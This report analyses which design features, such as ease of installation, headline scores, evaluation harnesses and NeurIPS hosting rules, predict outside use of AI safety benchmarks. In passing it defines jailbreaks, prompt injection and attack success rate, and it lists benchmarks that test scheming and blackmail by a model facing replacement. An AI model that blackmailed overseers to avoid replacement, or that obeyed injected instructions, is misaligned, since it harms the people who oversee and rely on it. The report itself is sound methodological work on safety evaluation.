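# Design features that predict whether a safety benchmark attracts outside researchers

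## Safety benchmarks and how their use by outside researchers is measured

An AI benchmark is a shared test for AI models. It consists of test items (questions, prompts, or simulated environments in which a model acts), a scoring rule that turns the model's behaviour into numbers, and a procedure for running the test. The main reason to publish a benchmark is that teams who follow the same procedure on the same items can compare their scores. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. Its items are questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception, its scoring rule gives credit for truthful answers, and its procedure covers how to put the question to the model and who or what judges the reply.

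In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved speech recognition and machine translation towards what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework, which combined public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces modern benchmarks back to that arrangement. It defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a community of researchers has picked up as a shared framework for comparing methods, so a test nobody else runs is not yet a benchmark. That requirement is reasonable, but it makes it harder to ask why researchers pick up some tests and ignore others. This report therefore counts a test as a benchmark from the day its authors share it, whether or not anyone else uses it.

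### What makes a benchmark a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is meant to measure harmful, dishonest, unethical or unreliable behaviour, or resistance to misuse. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and argue that they differ in kind from other benchmarks, because their scores reflect a judgement about harm as well as a measurement of performance. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on any ordinary test of knowledge, but it may do worse on a safety test because it knows enough to help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 does not. The paper's examples include TruthfulQA, HarmBench (which tests whether models comply with harmful requests) and MACHIAVELLI (text-based games that score how ethically an AI agent behaves while it pursues its goals).

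The boundary between safety benchmarks and other benchmarks is loose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole field of AI safety as poorly defined and inconsistently measured, and catalogues of safety benchmarks support this. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists 144 open safety datasets, covering bias, toxicity, malicious instructions, sycophancy, power-seeking, moral values and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). It excludes images, code generation, general ability and most tests of factual accuracy. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists 195 benchmarks.

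The two lists show opposite trends. Röttger and colleagues count 43 new datasets in 2023 and 59 in 2024, whereas Solanke counts a peak of 57 benchmarks in 2023, followed by an 18% fall the next year. Any percentage of safety benchmarks depends on which list is used for the total.

TruthfulQA is a borderline safety benchmark. Röttger and colleagues exclude factuality tests unless they bear directly on safety, and they include TruthfulQA on that ground. They also found that model developers often present it as a test of capability. Many users of TruthfulQA, the most used benchmark on their list, may therefore not regard it as a safety benchmark.

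### Who counts as an outsider

An outside researcher is someone who neither built the benchmark nor works in the group that did. Uptake means that outside researchers run the benchmark and report results on it, rather than only citing it.

Outside use of a benchmark is easy to confuse with third-party evaluation of a model. Outside use depends on who made the benchmark, while third-party evaluation depends on who developed the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the second distinction to compare 186 first-party reports, in which developers assess their own models at release, with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. When Google tests its own Gemma 2 model on a university's dataset, the evaluation is first-party, but it still counts as outside use of the dataset. If an academic team launches a benchmark by running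 it on ten companies' models, that is a third-party evaluation, but it doesn't count as uptake because the team made the benchmark.

Outside use is harder to measure when companies build both models and benchmarks. Of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review, 75 had at least one author from industry. Meta contributed to 13 and Anthropic to nine. If a developer reports results on a dataset that its own staff wrote, a simple tally of reports still counts that as a use. The problem is probably growing. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) looked up who wrote the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025. Industry supplied 43.9% of the authors overall, and 49.3% for benchmarks that first appeared that year. It is also unclear who belongs to "the group that did" in a company with thousands of staff.

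### The available measures

Nobody keeps a central register of who ran which benchmark. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, a statistical study of 31 safety benchmarks, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) state that adoption therefore cannot be measured directly, and they use proxies instead. Five proxies are in general use, and each is flawed in a different way.

Citations are the easiest measure of outside use to collect. To calculate a figure called citation density, Chu and colleagues drop self-citations and divide the rest by the number of days since the paper's public release, so that older papers don't rank higher just because of their age. Citation density doesn't distinguish papers that ran a benchmark from papers that only cite it. The SafetyPrompts review, for example, cites ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, as a dataset about ethical norms. Röttger and colleagues ran no model on it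 or on the other 143 datasets in the review, because their purpose was to catalogue them. A citation index records this citation the same way as one from a paper that tested twenty models on ETHICS.

Citation counts can also misrepresent how much a benchmark is used. Solanke points out that AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations while still a preprint. But the paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced an automatic method for attacking language models, and many researchers cite it for the attack. Citation counts can also be too low, because someone who runs a benchmark as part of a larger package may cite only the package.

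GitHub stars are public bookmarks on a code repository. Anyone can add one with a single click, without using the code. Four of the 31 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied had no repository to star. Across that sample, star density (stars per day) and citation density had a moderate correlation of 0.47. If both closely tracked actual use, the correlation should be higher.

Download counts are often unavailable and can mislead, though they seem closer to a measure of actual use, since a researcher has to obtain the data before running it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, publishes them. GitHub shows the equivalent figures only to people who maintain a repository, and exactly half of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review are on GitHub alone. Published counts also combine downloads by people and by scripts. One researcher debugging a pipeline may add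 dozens of downloads in an afternoon, while a laboratory that keeps a local copy and uses it all year adds one.

Release publications are the technical reports, model cards and blog posts that developers issue with new models. They are a closer proxy for uptake than the others, because a developer that reports a score has normally run the test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) relies on them for this reason. It selects benchmarks starting from five recent release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on the assumption that a benchmark which several developers chose independently is "load-bearing evidence of capability". The assumption of independence seems too generous, because developers read each other's reports and have an obvious motive to publish the numbers that their rivals published.

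The larger fault of this measure is that it misses some benchmark use. University researchers do not release frontier models, so their use of a benchmark never appears. Developers also choose which benchmarks to highlight, and Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that these reflect everything a company runs internally. Matching names also takes work, since the same test may be "SWE-bench Verified" in one report and "SWEBench-V" in another.

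The last proxy is inclusion in a larger suite, such as an evaluation harness (shared software that runs many benchmarks on many models through one interface). Inclusion means that the maintainers thought the benchmark was worth the effort of adding, and it makes the benchmark easier for everyone else to run. It does not mean that anyone runs it, but one inclusion can lead to hundreds of runs that leave no other trace.

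A more direct method is to read the papers and count the experiments. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) did this for AI models for satellite and aerial imagery. The three most used benchmarks accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and the rest were spread over 398 others. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. No such count seems to exist for AI safety, presumably because the work is tedious and the literature is enormous.

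A central record of benchmark results may be on its way. *Evaluation Cards*, a proposal for standard reporting, comes with a monitoring tool that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Those results cover less than 3% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, even if each belongs to a different pairing. The tool records only what people reported in places it can reach, so its contents depend on their reporting habits.

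### How uneven the use is

The best count of how often safety datasets are used is still the one in the SafetyPrompts review, which Röttger and colleagues published in April 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They took the 50 top-ranked entries on 25 July 2024 from Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Those entries came from 29 model releases. For each release, Röttger and colleagues checked which safety datasets the developer had reported results on.

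Thirteen of the 29 releases reported no safety evaluation. Of the 16 that did, 11 used undisclosed private data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used nothing else. The other 13 reported results on at least one open dataset. They used 14 open datasets in total, six of which appeared in only one release. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, in six. Three more datasets, all concerned with toxic text or hostile prompts, appeared in three releases each. The total would have been smaller without Google's Gemma 2, which reported results on seven open datasets.

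Röttger and colleagues then looked inside nine popular suites and leaderboards, six of them general and three specific to safety.

| Where Röttger and colleagues looked | Safety datasets in use | In only one place | Most used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 model releases (July 2024) | 14 | 6 | TruthfulQA (8), BBQ (6) |
| 9 suites and leaderboards | 26 | 17 | TruthfulQA (4); BBQ, ETHICS and three others (3 each) |

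TruthfulQA and BBQ are near the top of both tallies. Three suites include ETHICS, but it is not among the five datasets that developers reported most. A benchmark can therefore be available without being run as often, but the two tallies are too small to measure the difference.

Developers used 14 of the 144 datasets, but that figure slightly exaggerates the neglect. Only 112 of the datasets were made for evaluation; the rest were for training models or building content filters. The list of datasets also runs to 17 December 2024, while the list of models stops in July, so some datasets did not exist when the developers were choosing. Use is still uneven if we count only the 85 datasets published before 2024, since 14 is about one in six of those. Developers also favoured older datasets. The five they used most all date from 2020 or 2022, while more than two thirds of the catalogue dates from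 2023 or later.

These counts date from 2024 and cover models of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which their developers have since replaced several times, so a newer count is preferable where one exists. The closest is by Baack and colleagues, who examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The second figure is close to the six in 14 for safety datasets a year earlier, which suggests that scattered, one-off use is common across the industry and not specific to safety.

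The study by Baack and colleagues is not a true update, though, because it covers benchmarks of every kind. It also leaves out model cards, where developers tend to put their safety results, so safety benchmarks probably got more use in 2025 than the data show. And because the researchers started from the announcements, they have no figure for the benchmarks that nobody used.

Solanke's catalogue, from April 2026, puts seven of its 195 benchmarks in a "Popular" tier and classes 137 GitHub repositories as stale. However, the tier is based on community standing or citations, not on how often a benchmark is run. Stanford HAI's annual survey, *Responsible AI* (2026), shows a broadly similar pattern, with nearly all leading developers reporting capability benchmarks while their reporting on responsible AI remains patchy.

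### Five candidate features and where they come from

Five design features might distinguish TruthfulQA from the datasets that appeared nowhere: how easy the benchmark is to run, whether it yields a single headline score, whether it has a public leaderboard, whether it works with the models researchers already use, and whether its scores plausibly improve as AI capabilities advance.

The main source for this way of thinking is the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a short guide by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, and Thomas Woodside, who helped to draft it in 2022. Hendrycks has unusual standing on the subject. He contributed MMLU and MATH, two of the most widely reported tests of language models, and is also the first author of ETHICS. The guide treats clear evaluation as perhaps the most important quality of a benchmark, and advises its makers to:

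- include enough items to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually means a few thousand;
- use the field's standard metric, normally accuracy, unless there is a very good reason not to;
- give the score a clear floor and ceiling, and report human and random performance beside it;
- keep the test objective and avoid updating it, so that scores stay comparable over time;
- report as few numbers as possible, averaging over subcategories even where that feels crude;
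- prefer, where possible, tasks on which a model could beat human experts.

The rest of the checklist concerns barriers to entry:

- do not combine several branches of machine learning in one test, because few researchers have the skills for all of them;
- write clean, documented code, and avoid software packages that industry laboratories ban;
- show in the first paper that progress is possible, with a trivial baseline and a method that beats it;
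- make the test hard, since researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there is little left to do;
- keep human judges out of the scoring, because they are expensive and academics need ethics-board approval to use them.

Hendrycks and Woodside also advise designers to know the research community they are building for, draw on several sources of variation so that the benchmark is harder to game, and monitor how people use it after release.

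The guide covers ease of running and the single score directly, but it covers compatibility only in part, through the warnings about mixed fields and banned software. It does not mention leaderboards, although a leaderboard needs a standard metric and a test that never changes. Its advice on capability progress is only that a benchmark should connect to a real problem and leave room to develop new methods. The AI researcher Jason Wei addresses capability more directly in *successful language model evals*, where he observes that successful tests often measure things "central to intelligence", such as language understanding or mathematics. He also wants near-perfect grading, because researchers who disagree with how a test graded their model may immediately dismiss the test. And he warns against tests that models master too quickly, which he says is why people stopped using the language benchmarks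 GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Hendrycks and Woodside think that the qualities of a benchmark multiply. They name six: ease of use, cost, connection to a real problem, tractability, resistance to gaming and the feasibility of new methods. A deficiency in even one "may entirely prevent the benchmark from having impact". For example, if a benchmark scores 0.9 out of 1 on five of these qualities and 0.1 on the sixth, its average is 0.77 but the product is 0.06. If they are right, a benchmark with one serious flaw does about as badly as one with many, and a few benchmarks should get most of the use. The 2024 counts fit this pattern, but they would look much the same if researchers copied each other's choices, a process called preferential attachment that Hendrycks and Woodside also describe.

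All of this is practitioners' advice. The guide contains no data, no list of failed benchmarks and no comparison between benchmarks that followed the checklist and those that did not. Hendrycks knows from experience what successful benchmarks look like, but unsuccessful ones may also have had clean code and a single score. The centre later ran SafeBench, a prize competition for new safety benchmarks, but judges chose the winners, so the prizes do not test which benchmarks users adopt. Some of the advice is also dated. Keeping a test unchanged makes results easy to compare across years, but it also makes it easy for the questions to leak into the training data of later models. Baack and colleagues say benchmarks can reduce this risk by refreshing their questions, though older models must then be rerun. The study by Chu and colleagues comes closest to testing the checklist, but it covers only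 some of the items, including ease of running.

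## How easy the benchmark is to run

To get a score on a benchmark, an outside researcher has to install the code, obtain the test items and a model to test, run the model on the items, and grade its answers. A benchmark is easy to run if these steps take little time and money. Ease should matter for uptake because researchers usually have a choice. Someone with a new defence against jailbreaks could test it on any of several jailbreak benchmarks, and can switch to another if the first is hard to get working. The Center for AI Safety warns in its guide that researchers who can't understand how to use a benchmark "might just give up".

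### Installing the code

Chu and colleagues tested how easily an outsider could run the code from 31 benchmark papers that appeared between 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, and 1 November 2024. Twelve of the papers concern jailbreaks, 13 concern hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), and six concern prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text that divert the model reading it). Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, downloaded each available repository, followed its instructions and tried to run its example scripts on a server with four A100 graphics processors. They worked independently, gave up on a repository after four hours of set-up and debugging, and spent more than 220 hours in total. Where their results differed, the team recorded the better one.

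The table shows what happened, in numbers of papers worked back from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran as published | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Repository without code | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No repository | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The 12 papers in the top row are the 39% that Chu and colleagues highlight. This is a share of all 31 papers, not of repositories as their abstract states. Only 27 papers had a repository, and 24 of those repositories contained code, so half of the benchmarks with code ran without changes.

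The usual faults were scripts that required a different version of a library or pointed to a folder on the author's own computer. All three outright failures happened during set-up. Of the 24 repositories with code, five had a flawless installation guide, four had a guide that worked but didn't list software versions, 14 had a guide with errors, and one had no useful guide.

Even when a benchmark worked, the testers needed about 120 minutes on average to get from the start of set-up to a finished example, including the example's running time. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 researchers with experience in language-model safety about how long they typically spend finding out whether a repository is usable when nobody requires them to use it. Thirty-two said less than two hours, and the other ten said two to four. The average working benchmark therefore takes about as long as three quarters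 of these researchers would allow. The comparison is rough, since a few slow repositories can pull up an average and people who have already settled on a benchmark are presumably more patient. But many outsiders would take longer than the two testers, who knew the field and had four expensive processors.

Software can also stop working after publication. The OpenAI Python library, which programs use to send questions to OpenAI's models, changed its interface in version 1.0.0. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use this library, and six of those had trouble with the change. Four called the old interface without recording which version they needed, and two mixed old and new calls, so no single version worked. One tester rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote wrapper code or patched the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run, but their tests now differed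 slightly. Someone comparing their scores would not know this, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Data, models and answers

Getting the test items is usually easier than getting the code to run. In the same sample, 27 of the 31 papers made their data available, but only 19 explained how to use it.

Data can become unavailable, though. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, is no longer at its original source because The Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company, filed a copyright notice. Its entry in *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, carries a warning about this. Some benchmark authors withhold items to keep them out of future models' training data. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who describe eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source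 Repository of AI Evaluations*, report difficulty getting results on private test sets because each group restricts access in its own way.

An outside researcher also needs a model to test. A commercial model requires an account and a budget, and a large open one requires graphics processors. With a safety benchmark, sending a company's model hundreds of requests for help with weapons or fraud may also breach the company's terms of use.

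The cost of generating answers depends on the number of items, the length of the answers and the number of times the researcher repeats each item. Researchers economise on all three. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran ten families of benchmarks and capped the number of questions in six of them to save money. The caps were 800 questions for GSM8K (school mathematics), 750 for MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), and between 100 and 300 for each task in the other four families. Each model answered every question five times, so the six capped families alone could still require up to 18,505 answers per model.

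Repeats are necessary because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Abbas and colleagues choose the number of repeats with a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic. They pick 100 items at random, run each one ten times, and compute two quantities from the 1,000 answers. One is E[σᵢ²], the average variance of the model's score on a single item. The other is Var(x̄), the variance of the average scores from one item to the next. They then look for a number of repeats, K, such that

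E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Suppose the variance between repeated runs of the same item is 0.04 and the variance between items is 0.16. With one run per item, the run-to-run variance is a quarter of the between-item variance, which is not negligible. Averaging five runs reduces it to 0.008, or a twentieth. Further repeats would cost money and add little precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from which items the benchmark contains.

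Benchmarks that place an agent in a simulated environment are the hardest to run. Most benchmarks in Inspect Evals need about half a gigabyte of memory, but some that run inside Docker containers (sealed copies of a whole software environment) need up to 32 gigabytes, and the maintainers recommend 65 gigabytes of extra disk space for such benchmarks. Agent benchmarks also tend to have few tasks, which differ greatly from one another. If an agent fails all of them, someone has to read the logs to find out whether the model was incapable or a tool was broken. Abbas and colleagues require their contributors to do this by hand.

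### What grading costs

Safety benchmarks mostly use one of four grading methods. In multiple choice, a few lines of code compare the model's letter with the correct one. Other benchmarks use a classifier, a model trained for one labelling job, such as marking each answer as harmful or harmless. Others use a judge, a general-purpose language model that marks each answer according to written instructions, or pay people to do the same.

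For example, one benchmark in the Inspect Evals catalogue has 500 prompts on national security and public safety, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. If the average is 5.5 questions per prompt, grading one model requires answering about 2,750 questions.

Prices vary between providers and change often, so these estimates assume $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is plausible for a strong commercial model. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) They also assume 200-token prompts and 600-token answers. Generating the 500 answers costs $8, nearly all of it for writing. A judge that handles one question at a time reads about 1,000 tokens each time, for the prompt, the answer, its instructions and the question. If it also writes 100 tokens of explanation per question, the grading costs about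 $21. Asking all the questions about an answer in a single call reduces this to about $10, because the judge reads the answer only once.

| Grading method | Generating 500 answers | Grading them | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | $0.44 | nothing | 150-token questions, five-token replies |
| Classifier | $8 | about $1 | half an hour on a processor rented at $2 an hour |
| Model as judge | $8 | $10 to $21 | same price as the tested model |
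| Human raters | $8 | $1,000 | three raters per answer, two minutes each, $20 an hour |

Human grading is far more expensive than the rest, and an academic team may also have to wait for an ethics board's approval. The $1,000 estimate is probably too low for this benchmark, since a grader paid $20 an hour cannot tell whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

The advice to prefer multiple choice over a judge because it is cheaper was better for older models than it is for reasoning models. On these figures, the judged benchmark costs about 65 times as much to run as the multiple-choice one, $29 against 44 cents. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for that text. A thousand tokens of reasoning per item would add $12.50 to every row of the table. Multiple choice would then cost about $13 and the judged version about $41,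 only three times as much.

For a question-and-answer benchmark with automatic grading, testing one model on 500 items costs less than most employers pay for the two hours a researcher spends getting the code to work. Set-up is therefore the main expense for anyone who wants a single score. In large comparisons, running the benchmark costs more than setting it up. Testing 20 models five times each would cost about $2,900 with a judge model and without reasoning, or about $100,000 with human raters.

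Outside researchers also need the judge model used in the original paper to get comparable scores. Once its developer retires that model, nobody can reproduce the published scores exactly. Classifiers with public weights avoid this problem, but researchers need hardware to run them.

### Whether benchmarks that run get more citations

Chu and colleagues also looked for a link between working code and influence. They compared the 31 benchmark papers with 382 non-benchmark papers on the same three topics. The benchmark papers were more likely to have a public repository (87% against 44%), and their repositories gained GitHub stars faster. The two groups did not differ significantly in citation density (p = 0.309; the usual threshold for significance is 0.05).

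The most relevant result comes from the 31 benchmark papers alone. The team grouped them by whether the code ran and found that citation density differed among the groups. They then compared the groups in pairs with Dunn's test, which uses the papers' rank order. Papers with runnable code had a higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as did papers whose code ran without modification (p = 0.005). Papers whose code needed modification did not differ significantly from papers with no accessible code.

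Chu and colleagues take this to mean that popularity goes with runnable code, and that merely publishing code is not enough. I think the tests support less than that, because Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between papers with working code and papers with faulty code. Papers with working code got significantly more citations than papers with no code, and papers with faulty code did not, but those two results don't show that working and faulty code differ from each other. According to the table of outcomes, 21 papers had code that ran, three had code that did not, and seven had no code, so a test involving the group of three had little chance of detecting a difference. A simpler explanation is that papers with any code get more citations than papers without it. Chu and colleagues tested something close to this, comparing papers by whether code and data were available, and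 the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

The study is correlational. Authors who take trouble over their code may also write better papers, and Chu and colleagues say they could not control for scientific quality. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. In the survey, 20 of the 42 researchers said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, so some of the extra citations may come from people who approved of the repository but never ran a full test. On the other hand, if bad code mainly stops people from running a benchmark but they still cite it, citations would understate how much bad code reduces use.

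Chu and colleagues used automatic tools to score each repository on coding style, complexity, ease of maintenance and number of errors. They also recorded how often its authors updated it and how quickly they replied to users. None of these measures correlated significantly with citations or stars. That fits the survey, in which 36 of 42 respondents said they would accept code that runs after some debugging. But this is weak evidence of no effect, because with so few papers and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In an exploratory regression, more coding errors were associated with more citations, but the team sensibly does not rely on this result.

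Author reputation had the strongest correlation with citations. The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated at 0.71 with its citation density and 0.73 with its raw citation count. The highest citation count among the authors correlated at 0.58 with GitHub stars. Industry involvement, region and publication venue showed no significant link. Prominent authors did not have better scores from the automatic code tools, but their code could still have been more likely to run, so reputation may explain part of the link between working code and citations.

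The paper's emphasis has changed between versions. The abstract of the first version stresses that benchmark papers have no citation advantage over other papers, and that prominent authors get more citations without writing better code. The latest version, from March 2026, is framed as a study of adoption and concludes that adoption is associated with both working code and author prominence. Readers who know only the first abstract may not realise that the paper contains a result about runnable code.

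### Evaluation harnesses

Once someone has set up a benchmark in an evaluation harness, later users don't have to repeat that work. The two most important harnesses for safety benchmarks are the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. According to *BenchMarker* (2026), an evaluation in Inspect consists of a task (the test items), a solver (the model or system that answers them) and a scorer (the grading rule). Because these parts are separate, a researcher can swap in a different model without changing the items or the grading. Inspect also supports tool use and multi-step agents, whereas EleutherAI's harness and the similar packages OpenCompass and LightEval focus mostly on standard datasets, according to *EvalSense* (2026), a toolkit built on Inspect.

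Inspect Evals is the collection of benchmarks written for Inspect. The instructions in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) give one command to install it and another to run a test on a chosen benchmark and model. The second command works for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several other providers, and for open models on the user's machine. This removes the problems that took up two hours per benchmark for Chu's testers, such as conflicting library versions, hard-coded folders and a different way of entering account keys in every repository.

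The maintainers do that work instead, and it takes considerable effort. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers, to rewrite published benchmarks for the collection. Each rewritten benchmark had to give scores within 5% of the original. Larger gaps were fairly common, because authors often leave out details such as the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Contributors were supposed to check scores on the whole dataset, but often had to use a random subset costing at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the items. A harness may therefore introduce small errors, but they are the same for everyone who uses it.

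About one in five entries in the Inspect Evals catalogue, as it stood in June 2026, appears under the headings Safeguards, Scheming or Bias. They include tests of:

- whether agents carry out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) or obey instructions planted by a third party;
- hazardous knowledge, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons;
- susceptibility to jailbreaks, and honesty under pressure to lie;
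- social bias (BBQ);
- blackmail by a model that faces replacement, and other signs of scheming.

The catalogue also lists TruthfulQA, but under Knowledge, which matches how many developers use it. It has no entry for ETHICS or for any suite of text-based games like MACHIAVELLI. However, NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* shows that EleutherAI's harness includes both ETHICS and TruthfulQA.

It is hard to say whether including a benchmark in a harness increases its use. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* claims that hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations have used the harness, and outsiders clearly use Inspect as well. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran its agent benchmarks through Inspect and most of the others through OpenCompass with its default settings. But these facts are about the harnesses, and they don't show how many people ran a given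 benchmark because it was included or how many would have run it anyway.

A proper test would compare a benchmark's use before and after it joined the collection with that of similar benchmarks that stayed out. Nobody seems to have done this, and the maintainers' selection criteria would make it difficult. Abbas and colleagues look for benchmarks that already have citations, come from major laboratories or academic groups, and have existing results to compare against. Benchmarks in the collection would therefore be more popular than the rest even if inclusion had no effect.

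EleutherAI's harness includes both ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so something other than easy access must explain the gap between them in Röttger's 2024 count of developers' reports. This is weak evidence against ease of use having a strong effect.

Getting a benchmark into Inspect Evals has also become harder. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains it, accepts new code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other authors can add their benchmark to a public register that links to their code and documentation. This makes the benchmark easier to find, but users still have to rely on the authors' code.

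### Hosting rules at NeurIPS

Harness maintainers can only help with benchmarks that they can find and download. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tried to address this when benchmarks are published. Its Datasets and Benchmarks track has published dataset and benchmark papers since 2021, and many safety benchmark developers aim to publish there. But Joaquin Vanschoren, who helps run the track's metadata rules, acknowledges in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that quite a few of the datasets and benchmarks the track accepted are no longer accessible, and that people find it hard to load the data for testing models.

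In 2024 the organisers only encouraged authors to supply standard documentation. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, explain that many found this burdensome, because the tools were immature, and that better tools made it reasonable to insist the following year. Under the rules that NeurIPS (2025) set:

- new datasets must be on a dedicated site, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML, or on a custom one if the data requires it;
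- reviewers must be able to get the data without writing to the authors;
- authors must supply a Croissant file, a machine-readable description that lets software load the data automatically;
- code must be documented and executable.

The NeurIPS organisers can reject a paper without review if it breaks the access rules. The *Instruction Guide* also requires authors to confirm that they ran their Croissant file through an online checker, which tests whether the file is valid and the data loads.

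The first year went fairly smoothly. NeurIPS reports in its own review of the 1,995 submissions that over 80% of accepted papers used one of the four recommended hosting sites. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 77% found the datasets easy to access, about 10% had difficulties, and 11% had not looked at the data. Of 851 authors, 82% had no trouble with hosting.

However, the rules deal mainly with data, which was not the main obstacle in the sample that Chu and colleagues tested. The automatic check covers the Croissant file but doesn't test whether the code runs on a fresh machine. Reviewers could run the code themselves, but if one in nine did not open the data, it seems unlikely that many spent two hours installing software. Requiring authors to submit a small example that a conference server could run would probably help outsiders more.

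NeurIPS's data rules don't apply to benchmarks that consist of an environment for agents. The *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* tells their authors to follow only the code-hosting guidelines. The guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) keep this exemption, although they now require information on bias and limitations for datasets. The exemption makes sense because there is no dataset to describe, but it means that the benchmarks that take the most work to set up get the least automatic checking.

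## A single headline score

A headline score is the one number that people usually quote as a benchmark's result, such as the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. It saves space, because a paper comparing five methods on four benchmarks needs 20 numbers if each benchmark has one score and 160 if each has eight. It also makes clear which method did better, which is debatable when a method beats its rival on five measures and loses on three. Readers who don't know the benchmark can still follow the result from a single score. The guide from the Center for AI Safety warns designers that "a person's short-term memory can't store a dozen subtly different numbers".

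Machine-learning papers rely heavily on bare scores. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers from leading language and vision conferences. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, only 31 reported a test of statistical significance and only 26 gave any kind of error bar.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a headline score increases uptake. Chu and colleagues compared benchmarks by their code, upkeep, authors, institutions and place of publication, but not by the form of their scores. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Most neglected safety benchmarks therefore probably have a simple percentage already, so having one may not distinguish them from the benchmarks researchers use. A simple percentage can't be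 enough to attract researchers, though lacking one could still put them off.

### Floors, ceilings and room to improve

People need to know whether a score is good. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% and a perfect model gets 100%, so anyone can tell roughly how good a score of 62% is. Other metrics lack these reference points. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the right answer, and ask what a loss of 1.8 would mean. They think researchers avoid metrics without a clear ceiling because existing models may already have reached the ceiling.

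Low scores at launch leave outside researchers room to publish improvements. If the best model already gets 90%, only ten points remain for all later work, and each gain is harder to prove than the last. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, as does going from 98% to 98.1%. Detecting the first rise typically takes a few thousand test items, but *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) estimates that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

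When a benchmark's first paper includes a trivial baseline and a better method, the gap between them is evidence that work on the problem produces progress, and the better method gives outsiders a target to beat. A researcher deciding how to spend the next six months has good reason to want both.

### Attack success rate in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench both measure whether a language model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get harmful help from it. Both usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that get the model to do the harmful thing. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour y as

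attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ′, y)

where N is the number of test prompts, xᵢ′ is the model's answer to prompt i, and c is 1 if a classifier judges that the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The rate runs from 0% to 100%, and people can read it from either side. Someone who builds attacks wants a high number and someone who builds defences wants a low one, so the same benchmark can serve two groups of researchers.

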